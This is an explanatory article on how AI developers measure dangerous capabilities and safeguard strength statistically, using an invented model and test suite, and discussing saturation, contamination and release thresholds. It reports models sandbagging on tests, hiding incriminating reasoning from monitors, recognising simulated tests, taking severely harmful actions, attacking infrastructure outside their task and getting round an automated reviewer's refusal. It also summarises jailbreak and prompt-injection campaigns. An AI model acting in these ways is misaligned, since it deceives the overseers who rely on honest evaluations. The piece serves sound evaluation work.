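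It is much clearer that current models could sandbag on dangerous-capability tests than that they do so of their own accord. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without the company's monitors noticing, but mainly in tests where it pushed the model to evade them. It also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. Reading Astra's reasoning therefore gives a developer weaker evidence against sandbagging than reading Sol's did.

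A more immediate problem for propensity tests is that models may recognise that they are being tested. In a simulated version of its most serious incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on a real system, or they might wrongly assume that it is simulated too and cause real damage, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world.

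Astra never attacked the infrastructure around its hardest ExploitGym tasks, whereas Sol did so in 55.4 per cent of attempts at maximum reasoning effort. This is strong evidence that the two models differ under those conditions. But OpenAI had planted only two such targets in one unusual kind of task, and it warns that the result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

The developer can make a low capability score more convincing by checking it against other evidence. If M-2.1 does worse than M-2.0 on CY-4 but better at ordinary programming, the team should look for a fault or deliberate underperformance before accepting the score. It can also train a copy of the model further on similar tasks and test it again. A large jump in the score after a little training would suggest that the model already had much of the ability, though heavier training might teach it something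 new. If doubt remains and the score is anywhere near the alert threshold, the developer should assess the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

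## Comparing results with a threshold and with the previous release

Once a reviewer has signed off on the run, the developer can ask whether the new model is more capable than the last one and whether it may have reached the alert threshold. Both answers need a margin of error, because a different set of similar tasks would have produced somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that AI developers tend to print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. In January 2026, NIST released draft guidance on automated tests, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores, according to the news site Executive Gov.

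CY-4, a test suite invented for this example, has 200 tasks and an alert threshold of 60 per cent. M-2.0 solves 88 tasks (44 per cent) and M-2.1 solves 104 (52 per cent), with one attempt at each task and the same tools and budget. The example treats the suite as one test to keep the arithmetic short, but in practice the developer would score each step of the attack separately.

### Comparing the two models task by task

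The totals leave out which tasks each model solved. In the invented results, the models agree on 156 tasks and disagree on 44:

| | M-2.0 solves it | M-2.0 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-2.1 solves it | 74 | 30 | 104 |
| M-2.1 fails | 14 | 82 | 96 |
| Total | 88 | 112 | 200 |

M-2.1 gains 30 tasks and loses 14, a net gain of 16 out of 200, or 8 percentage points. To find the margin of error, the team gives each task a difference score: +1 if only the new model solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. The average is 0.08. Miller's formula for paired results uses the variance of these scores, which measures how widely they spread around that average:

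variance = 44/200 − 0.08² = 0.2136

standard error = √(0.2136/200) = 0.0327, or about 3.3 points

95% confidence interval = 8 ± 1.96 × 3.27, or about 1.6 to 14.4 points

If the team repeated the exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95 per cent of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true gain. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

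Someone who had only the two totals would have to treat them as separate samples and add their variances. The standard error would be √((0.44 × 0.56 + 0.52 × 0.48)/200), or about 5 points, and the interval would run from about −1.8 to 17.8. Because that interval includes zero, the same run would appear to give no clear evidence of a gain. Pairing reduces the standard error because models tend to fail the same tasks. Miller calls the extra precision "free", but it is available only if the developer kept the result of every task for both models.

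Another check uses only the 44 disagreements. If the models were equally capable, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would happen about 2.3 per cent of the time. This is the exact McNemar test, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses to compare methods on the same items.

These calculations treat CY-4's tasks as a sample from a much larger set of similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on the larger set "generalized accuracy" and performance on the tasks in the test "benchmark accuracy". NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, notes that two models can differ significantly on the tasks in the test but not on the larger set. The developer of M-2.1 needs the generalized figure because no real water utility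 will match a CY-4 task exactly. NIST also describes a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. It can give narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data.

### Testing the alert threshold

M-2.1's score of 52 per cent is below the alert threshold of 60 per cent, but its true score could be higher. The standard error of a single score is √(0.52 × 0.48/200), or about 3.5 points. Since the team only needs to know how high the true score could plausibly be, it calculates a one-sided upper bound by adding 1.645 standard errors to the score. This bound is about 57.8 per cent, which is also below the threshold.

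That calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. CY-4 actually has 40 families of five related tasks, such as five versions of the same practice network, and a model that can solve one will often solve the others. The 200 results therefore contain less information than 200 unrelated ones would. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

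design effect = 1 + (family size − 1) × correlation within families = 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8

With a correlation of 0.2, CY-4 is as precise as a test with about 111 independent tasks. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.8 to 4.7 points, and the upper bound rises to about 59.8 per cent.

A margin of 0.2 points is too small to rely on. A correlation of 0.23 would raise the bound above 60, and the correlation is uncertain with so little data. The developer also can't use a correction from another suite. When Miller applied clustered standard errors to Anthropic models, the standard error tripled on one reading test and grew by only 10 per cent on another.

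The comparison with M-2.0 needs the same adjustment. If the difference scores were also correlated at 0.2 within families, the interval for the gain would widen to about −0.6 to 16.6 points, which includes zero. The correlation may well be lower for differences than for scores, because subtracting one model's result from the other's cancels some of the difficulty shared by a family. The team should calculate it from the data.

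Suppose the team also judges that prompts and tools it hasn't tried could add five points. Adding them to the simple bound gives 62.8 per cent:

| Invented calculation for M-2.1 | Result | Below 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 52.0% | Yes |
| Upper bound, tasks treated as independent | 57.8% | Yes |
| Upper bound, allowing for related tasks | 59.8% | Barely |
| Simple upper bound plus 5 points for untried elicitation | 62.8% | No |
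| Related-task bound plus 5 points | 64.8% | No |

The team therefore cannot rule out that M-2.1 has reached the alert threshold, and it has to consider that in the release decision. It should count each allowance only once. The developer in the earlier virology example subtracted its allowances for elicitation and statistical error when it set the threshold. CY-4's threshold allows only for progress before the next full run, so the team adds the other allowances to the score.

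The two allowances also have to be reduced in different ways. Running ten times as many independent tasks would cut the simple allowance for sampling error from 5.8 points to 1.8. It would not change the five-point allowance for elicitation, which comes from a judgement about untried methods. The team can reduce that allowance only by trying some of those methods.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

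If M-2.1 had solved only 90 tasks, with 23 solved only by the new model and 21 only by the old, the gain would have been one point, with an interval from about −5.5 to 7.5. A developer could truthfully report finding no significant increase in cyber ability, even though the results would be compatible with a gain of seven points.

A smaller test is more likely to give false reassurance because it can more easily miss a real gain. If CY-4 had only 50 tasks and the models disagreed in the same proportions as in the main example, the interval for the eight-point gain would run from about −5 to 21, so it would include zero. Even with 200 tasks, a run like this one would fail to find a significant difference almost a third of the time if the true gain were eight points. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a suite would need about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point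 difference 80 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a decline in one category of its image tests, hateful content, as "not statistically significant". Hateful content is not a catastrophic risk, but if a cyber or biology test showed such a decline, readers would need the confidence interval to see how large the true decline could be.

Drug researchers have a better method for showing that a change does no serious harm. In a *non-inferiority test*, they decide in advance how much worse a new treatment may be, and it passes only if the data rule out anything worse than that. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia, which set a margin of 8 percentage points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, and the treatment passed because the 90 per cent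 interval, from −3.8 to 3.9, was within the margin.

For a dangerous ability, "worse" means more capable. Suppose the developer decides before the run that a gain of less than five points on CY-4 would not change its view of the risk. It can then say that M-2.1 is not materially more capable than M-2.0 only if the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is below five. In the main example the upper end is 14.4, so the developer cannot make this claim. It cannot make the claim in the imagined case either, where the difference is not significant but the upper end is 7.5. Under this rule, a small or noisy test makes the claim harder to support because it widens the interval.

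The developer has to set the margin before running the tests, because it is easy to choose one afterwards that the result will pass. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports a test of whether models stay accurate when another model challenges their answers. The researchers set a margin of five points before the runs. With their method, the interval for the change in accuracy ran from −1.5 to +6.1 points. The result passed because the largest plausible loss, 1.5 points, was smaller than the margin. It would have failed with a margin of one point.

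A margin set early can still be the wrong one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* used two points because that was the smallest difference its 2,000 items could detect, and it states that the figure is not based on a cost. This is reasonable for comparing the accuracy of two methods, but a developer assessing catastrophic risk should use the threat model to determine what gain would let more attackers succeed. If the suite is too small to detect that gain, it needs more tasks or more attempts at each.

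CY-4 would probably be too small. If M-2.0 and M-2.1 were equally capable but got different results on 22 per cent of tasks, M-2.1 would pass a five-point non-inferiority test only about a third of the time. The suite would need roughly 690 independent tasks to raise that chance to 80 per cent. It would need more if the tasks were related, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a version of the test for such clustered data.

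### Repeated attempts, many tests and repeated looks

Running each task several times is often cheaper than writing new ones. It reduces the error from the model's randomness, but not the error from the choice of tasks. Miller gives an example where the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from zero to one. Two attempts per task cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. For a suite of 198 questions, about the size of CY-4, the smallest difference that a developer could detect 80 per cent of the time falls from 13.2 points with one attempt per question to 7.5 with ten.

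The team has to average the attempts at each task before it calculates the margin of error. If it treated ten attempts at each of 200 tasks as 2,000 independent results, a score near 50 per cent would seem to have a margin of 2.2 percentage points either way. Under Miller's assumptions, the correct margin is about 4.4 points. Kaur found a related problem in the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful answers for four prompts. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent, but not the rate per answer, because Anthropic didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

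The developer can test its error bars by running M-2.0 twice and comparing the results. If many such comparisons produced "significant" differences much more than 5 per cent of the time, the error bars would be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind and cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

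Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing has changed between M-2.0 and M-2.1 and the developer compares them on 20 independent tests, it has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one difference that looks significant at the 5 per cent level. The usual remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each test, such as 0.25 per cent instead of 5 per cent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that ranking claims are justified only after both pairing and a correction like this one.

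Correcting for multiple comparisons can be dangerous when tests are meant to warn of increased risk, even if it suits a ranking of models. The correction reduces false alarms by making every real increase harder to detect, and missing a real increase is usually the worse error. The developer can instead skip the correction and check each alert on new tasks. No correction is needed to claim that M-2.1 is below the threshold on every test, because that claim requires every test's upper confidence bound to be below its threshold. If the model were above even one threshold, the bound for that test would have at most a 5 per cent chance of falling below it.

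Separate tests have wider margins of error, though, because each has fewer tasks. If CY-4 had about 67 tasks for each of its three steps, a score of 52 per cent on one step would have an upper bound of 62 per cent, before any allowance for related tasks or elicitation.

Staff can also mislead themselves by checking the results during the run and stopping when they like them. Five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference when none exists from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. The team should analyse the scores only after the planned number of tasks, or schedule checks in advance and use a stricter significance threshold at each. Someone still has to watch for crashed servers and escaping agents during the run, but that person doesn't need to see the scores.

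### No breaks in 300 attempts

For the safeguard test, suppose that testers make 300 independent attempts to get forbidden cyber help from the release version of M-2.1, and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance p of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%

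*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this approximation to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero.

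A bound of 1 per cent can still leave a large risk, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had exactly a 1 per cent chance of success, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to 0.1 per cent, the testers would need 2,995 clean attempts by Kaur's calculation, and 29,956 for 0.01 per cent. The largest of the eight public suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

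The bound is also a poor estimate of the actual rate, which could be far below 1 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later calculations out of caution can backfire. A developer that multiplied several upper bounds together would get a risk figure that was neither a realistic estimate nor a 95 per cent bound. The run record should read "no successes in 300 attempts; upper bound 1 per cent" so that nobody mistakes the bound for a measured rate.

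The result also depends on what the grader counts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three models. Attacks written in less widely used languages succeeded 96 per cent of the time when a program searched the answers for keywords, but 2.7 per cent when an AI grader judged them. A lenient grader could make the opposite error with M-2.1, missing several useful answers and giving a clean result.

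The attempts may not be independent either. Testers often write prompts by varying a few templates, and a safeguard that blocks one version will probably block the rest. The team can't measure this correlation when every attempt fails, because the results don't vary. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, a study of dental treatment in children, had the same problem and calculated the bound for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the 300 attempts on M-2.1 came from 30 templates with ten versions each, a rough calculation with those correlations gives upper bounds of 1, 5.3 and 9.5 per cent.

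Developers usually fix a safeguard when testers break it, and then test again. If a fix makes no difference and the true rate stays at 1 per cent, each new set of 300 attempts still has about a 5 per cent chance of being clean, meaning that no attempt succeeds. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one clean set is about 40 per cent. The developer should report every round, including those before the fix, and should run a fresh round after a clean one before relying on the result.

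### Attackers who learn from each attempt

The zero-failure formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Real attackers read the refusal, change their approach and try again, and they reuse whatever works.

Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in Gray Swan's November competition broke a model, but they did so 157,308 times, an average of 133 each. If every attempt had had the overall 2.8 per cent chance of success, anyone who made 100 attempts would have had about a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Some of the unsuccessful participants may have made only a few attempts, but skill and the reuse of working attacks probably explain much of the difference in success. A developer would learn little about what the best participants could do from 300 attempts by average ones.

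In a competition that NIST analysed with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several developers, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, and at least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models. A developer that tested one of those models with 300 ordinary attempts could have seen none succeed. After its own hijacking experiments, NIST advised evaluators to adapt their attacks to each system and to measure success over multiple attempts.

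OpenAI does some of this for Astra. In one set of tests, automated attackers read the model's answers and change strategy over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed. Gray Swan tests models with malicious instructions hidden in documents and websites. In that test, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though a determined attacker could make far more than 15 attempts.

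Kaur proposes treating a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, since an expert's hundredth prompt depends on the previous 99. If three experts each made 100 attempts on M-2.1 and all failed, the developer would have three trials with no successes. The formula gives an upper bound of 63 per cent on the chance that a similar campaign would succeed.

Expert testing can still be useful despite so high a bound, because a good campaign can provide much more evidence than a single prompt. Suppose a team of experts breaks weak safeguards 90 per cent of the time and strong ones 10 per cent of the time. The team is nine times as likely to fail against strong safeguards as against weak ones, so one clean campaign should multiply the developer's odds that the safeguards are strong by nine. If the team broke strong safeguards 85 per cent of the time, even five clean campaigns would multiply those odds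 by less than eight. These rates are hard to learn. The developer can let the experts attack a deliberately weakened version to see how often they succeed, but it rarely has a safeguard that it knows to be strong.

### Doubts that no interval covers

The interval around M-2.1's score accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers, but not for differences between CY-4's tasks and the work of attacking a water utility. If the practice networks are much simpler than real ones, M-2.1 could score 52 per cent on CY-4 and almost never succeed in an actual attack. The tasks could also omit the kind of help that a criminal group would find most useful. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval without fixing either problem.

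To reduce such doubts, *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to define the ability being tested precisely, justify their choice of tasks and check automated grading against human judgement on a sample. The network, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, left the interpretation of results out of the guide, so a developer still has to work out what a score of 52 per cent means for a threat.

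Safeguard tests have the same weakness. A clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate for prompts like those in the test, but Kaur points out that it sets no limit for other prompts unless the developer can show how they relate to the tested ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the harmful prompts had a similarity of 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. But most of the real queries came from ordinary users, so harmful prompts should look different from them. A fairer check would use real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

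The team should keep these doubts separate from the sampling error. It should report the calculated bound, state the elicitation allowance with its reasons, and describe in words how the tasks differ from a real attack. Widening M-2.1's interval by another ten points to cover the difference between CY-4 and a real utility would add a guess that readers could mistake for a measurement. Engineers who defend utilities could review the written description, or the team could run M-2.1 through a complete simulated attack. If the model succeeded there despite a moderate CY-4 score, the developer should give more weight to the simulation.

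## Replacing tests that have stopped measuring

A developer that keeps its suite fixed can compare each release with the last, but the comparison stops being useful once models solve nearly every task. If the developer switches to harder tasks, it can measure progress again but can't compare the new scores with the old ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which analysed 39 models on 14 benchmarks, calls this a "moving battery", because the set of informative tests keeps changing.

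### Saturation and contamination

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a test as *saturated* when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores are too close to tell the models apart reliably. If several models tie at 50 per cent, the test isn't saturated because it can still register an improvement. A test on which models match human experts isn't saturated either, as long as their scores still differ clearly.

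Age is a poor guide to which tests need replacing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 54.5 per cent for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9 per cent for those less than two years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

Saturation does little harm if the developer has already acted on the result. OpenAI suspects that two of its four tests for the "High" biological threshold are saturated, but it already treats GPT-6 Astra as High and applies the matching safeguards. Those tests can't show how close Astra is to the "Critical" level above, so OpenAI uses separate tests for that.

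In a safeguard test, a small change near the maximum score can still matter. OpenAI retired two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) because recent models had saturated them. On a newer test, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, up from 96.23 per cent, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent.

*Contamination* means that a model's training data contained the test tasks or their solutions. One sign is that the model scores much better on old tasks than on comparable tasks published after its training data ends. Another is that its answer includes details it was not given and did not work out. In a capability test, contamination usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a safeguard or propensity test, contamination is worse, because a model that has learned the right answers will look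 safer than it is.

### The replacement for ExploitBench

ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, was useful for measuring frontier models for only a few months. In May 2026, gentic.news reported that the leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached the highest tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. In September, Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

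OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated that score. In one task, it gave Astra the description and patch for a flaw from 2023. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws in the same engine, disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended.

| Model | ExploitBench | Version with newer flaws |
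|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 31.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.4% | 0% |

Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets of flaws are scored differently. On the original test, OpenAI combines a model's progress over five attempts and gives partial credit. For the newer flaws, it reports how often the model succeeded in running its own code. The newer flaws may also be harder. Scoring both sets by the same rule would rule out scoring as an explanation.

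The new version separates Astra from GPT-6 Sol much more clearly, but it has only 20 flaws, so each counts for five percentage points. It will also go out of date, because the next model's training data may include public discussion of these flaws. OpenAI put the months in the test's name, so readers can at least see how old the tasks are.

### Running old and new versions side by side

A *bridge run* means running the same models on an old and a new suite version so that the two sets of scores can be related. OpenAI did something close to this on 22 September, when it published results from slightly updated versions of five alignment tests. It reported new scores for Astra and for older models:

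| Test, at maximum reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, original | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated | Astra, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Attacks infrastructure outside its task | 55.4% | 59.6% | 0% |

If another model tried to get round the reviewer in 6 per cent of runs on the updated test, that rate would look worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's original score but better than Sol's score on the updated test.

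A bridge run needs at least two models because a new version of a test can affect models differently. Anthropic found this when it updated its software for a virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Rerunning only Opus 5 would have made the new version look harder, and rerunning only Mythos 5 would have made it look easier. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, which seems reasonable because both models score far above the expert average of 0.221. Near a threshold, though, the same shifts could change a decision.

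A developer can replace a suite in these steps:

1. Give the new suite its own version number and keep the old one in working order.
2. Carry over a core of unchanged tasks, chosen before anyone sees the new model's results, and report the core's score separately.
3. Set the new alert threshold from the threat model.
4. Run at least two models on both versions, with the same tools and budget.
5. Publish both sets of scores for one release. During that release, an alert on either version triggers closer assessment.

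The team should not fill the new suite with tasks that the previous model failed, because that would exaggerate the next model's improvement. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests has this problem, because OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 per cent of the high-risk biology prompts, while Astra refused 97.3 per cent. OpenAI says low scores for the older models are expected and don't represent ordinary use. It took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used in training, which helps to show that Astra hadn't simply learned to resist familiar attacks.

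The bridge run should happen before the old suite is saturated, because once every model scores 100 per cent, the old scores can't help interpret the new ones. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that frontier models start at between 0.1 and 10 per cent on a new benchmark, to leave room for progress. That is too low for a whole safety suite, because two models that score close to zero are as hard to compare as two that score close to 100. A mix of easy and hard tasks is safer.

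### Why the 60 per cent threshold can't be rescaled

Suppose the developer of the invented model M-2.1 expects its next model to come close to the ceiling of CY-4. It builds CY-5 from newer and harder practice networks, and runs both models on both suites:

| Invented results | CY-4 | CY-5 |
|---|---|---|
| M-2.0 | 44% | 25% |
| M-2.1 | 52% | 31% |
| Gain | 8 points | 6 points |

The team might try to convert CY-4's alert threshold of 60 per cent into a CY-5 score, but the answer depends on the method:

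- **Keep the ratio.** M-2.0's scores give 60 × 25/44, or about 34 per cent. M-2.1's give 60 × 31/52, or about 36 per cent.
- **Keep the difference.** M-2.0 scored 19 points lower on CY-5, which gives 41 per cent. M-2.1 scored 21 points lower, which gives 39 per cent.
- **Draw a straight line through both models.** Each point on CY-4 corresponds to 6/8, or 0.75, of a point on CY-5. The threshold is then 31 + 0.75 × 8, or 37 per cent.

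M-2.1's score of 31 per cent is below all of these thresholds, but its upper bound is about 38.2 per cent if CY-5 also has 200 tasks in families of five, with a correlation of 0.2. Judged by that bound, M-2.1 would be below the threshold only if the team kept the difference.

The straight line is also much less certain than it looks. The interval for the gain on CY-4 ran from 1.6 to 14.4 points, so even if every other number were exact, the converted threshold could be anywhere from about 34 to 61 per cent.

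Testing more models would narrow the range, but it would show only which CY-5 score usually goes with 60 per cent on CY-4. The team chose 60 per cent because of what it meant for an attack on a water utility, and the new tasks may relate to that attack differently. If CY-5 is harder mainly because its networks have better detection software, for example, a model with a low score could still be dangerous to a utility that has none.

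The team therefore has to set the CY-5 threshold from the threat model, and should do so before running either model on the new suite. It might hire people with just enough skill to break into a typical utility and ask them to attempt CY-5. If they solve 45 per cent of the tasks, and the team expects models to gain ten percentage points before the next full run, the alert threshold is 35 per cent. M-2.1's upper bound is above 35 per cent even without an allowance for untried elicitation, so the team can't rule out an alert on either suite.

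### What can replace a saturated test

For some abilities, a developer may struggle to write a harder test. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model beat the best human performance on every task in the company's automated research suite. By August, Anthropic was using a stronger internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its Risk Report that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". This made Anthropic less confident in its assessment of Model 2.

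Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 looked larger on some of the remaining measures than on others. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. On AECI, a broader capability measure, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month's progress.

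*Harder tasks* are the most repeatable replacement. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks were no longer informative but that a set of difficult ones still separated models. Reporting results by difficulty shows which tasks still separate models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top tier. But tests that use undiscovered flaws in real software do not last long, because a responsible tester reports the flaws, the vendor fixes them, and the solutions may become public.

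*Expert assessment* can go beyond any fixed task. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the goal of breaking into a well-protected browser and supervised it without offering ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test build lacked some of the real product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Another team would struggle to repeat this test once the vendor had fixed the flaws. Experts also disagree. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero out of four.

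*Usage data* shows what a model does in real work, but nobody can hold the work constant between releases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because the measure ignores quality. Staff surveys capture some of what the code count misses, but the answers depend on who responds and how the company words the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for Claude Opus 4.6 because most of its autonomy tests were saturated. METR disputed how far that evidence could support Anthropic's conclusion and recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers.

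*Measured research speed* is the measure closest to the danger, since the concern is that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it can attribute to AI, and says it has not seen one. This is the least repeatable of the four measures. The company can't rerun the same months without the model, so it has to judge how much of any acceleration came from AI rather than from new ideas, staff or computing power. The result also arrives late, because a doubling has to last for some time to count as sustained.

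When a developer's models reach the ceiling of its automated research tests, the developer should therefore use several of these measures and keep the questions and definitions fixed between releases. It should also keep running the old tests on smaller models, which may not have reached the ceiling.

### Changes made after seeing the result

Suppose the next invented model, M-2.2, scores 63 per cent on CY-4. The team declares CY-4 out of date, reports only a CY-5 score of 38 per cent and sets the CY-5 threshold at 40 per cent. Each decision might be defensible, but together they turn an alert into a pass. Readers would see no failure, because the only published score is below the only published threshold.

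Outsiders can't assume that a missing test was saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons. OpenAI's decision to retire two tests in Astra's system card is easier to trust because it reported their results one last time and explained what was wrong with them. In one biology test, some models had inferred from the name of a setting that each question had a single right answer. Astra was below the old threshold on both tests, so dropping them did not hide an alert.

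A saturated test is harder to deal with when the model has failed it. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people. These are good reasons to build a better test, but they don't show that the model is below that tier's threshold. Until the developer has better evidence, it should treat the score as an unresolved alert.

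A developer can also change the outcome by rewording a threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" those seeking them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries that the wording leaves out other routes to a weapon. The new wording may well be more precise, but for one release the developer should also state whether the model would have crossed the old threshold, just as it publishes scores from both versions of a test suite.

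A *change log* makes such changes visible. Each entry should state what changed, why, who approved it and whether anyone had already seen the new model's result. Two invented entries for CY-5 might be:

| Date and approver | Change | Reason | M-2.1's result already known? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, head of evaluations | Alert threshold set at 35% | Hired testers solved 45%; ten points subtracted for expected progress | No | No scores yet |
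| 19 March, head of evaluations | Task 118 removed | Reference solution fails | Yes | M-2.0 rises from 25.0% to 25.1%; M-2.1 from 31.0% to 31.2% |

The second change deserves more scrutiny because the team already knew the score, but the last column shows that it made almost no difference.

OpenAI's system card for Astra begins with a dated change log, which shows that OpenAI revised the alignment tests but not what it changed. The log also doesn't include an explanation of why Astra's score on the newer ExploitBench flaws is 39.0 per cent in OpenAI's launch table and 31.5 per cent in the card's appendix. The two figures may come from different settings or scoring rules, and OpenAI could have noted this in the log.

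## Using the results to decide on release

The invented model M-2.1 scored 52 per cent on CY-4, and its developer cannot rule out that it has reached the alert threshold of 60. The decision on whether to release it will be easier to defend if the developer wrote down, before running the test, which findings lead to which actions.

### A rule with three outcomes

For each threat, the developer should end up with one of three findings about the capability threshold:

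| Finding | When it applies | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Every upper bound, with its allowances, is under the alert threshold, or closer assessment shows that the model lacks the ability | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| Cannot be ruled out | The model may have passed the alert threshold, and closer assessment hasn't settled the question | Apply the safeguards meant for the capability threshold, and release only if they pass their tests |
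| Reached | Tests or experts show that the model has the ability | Apply and test the same safeguards, and check whether the model has also reached the next threshold up |

The last two rows deliberately require the same safeguards. If a developer could use weaker ones whenever its capability tests were inconclusive, it would benefit from poor tests. While the model's level is uncertain, the team's next step is to improve the capability tests, which might show that the model is below the threshold and allow the developer to relax the safeguards. Once the model has clearly reached the threshold, the same staff are more useful trying to break the safeguards.

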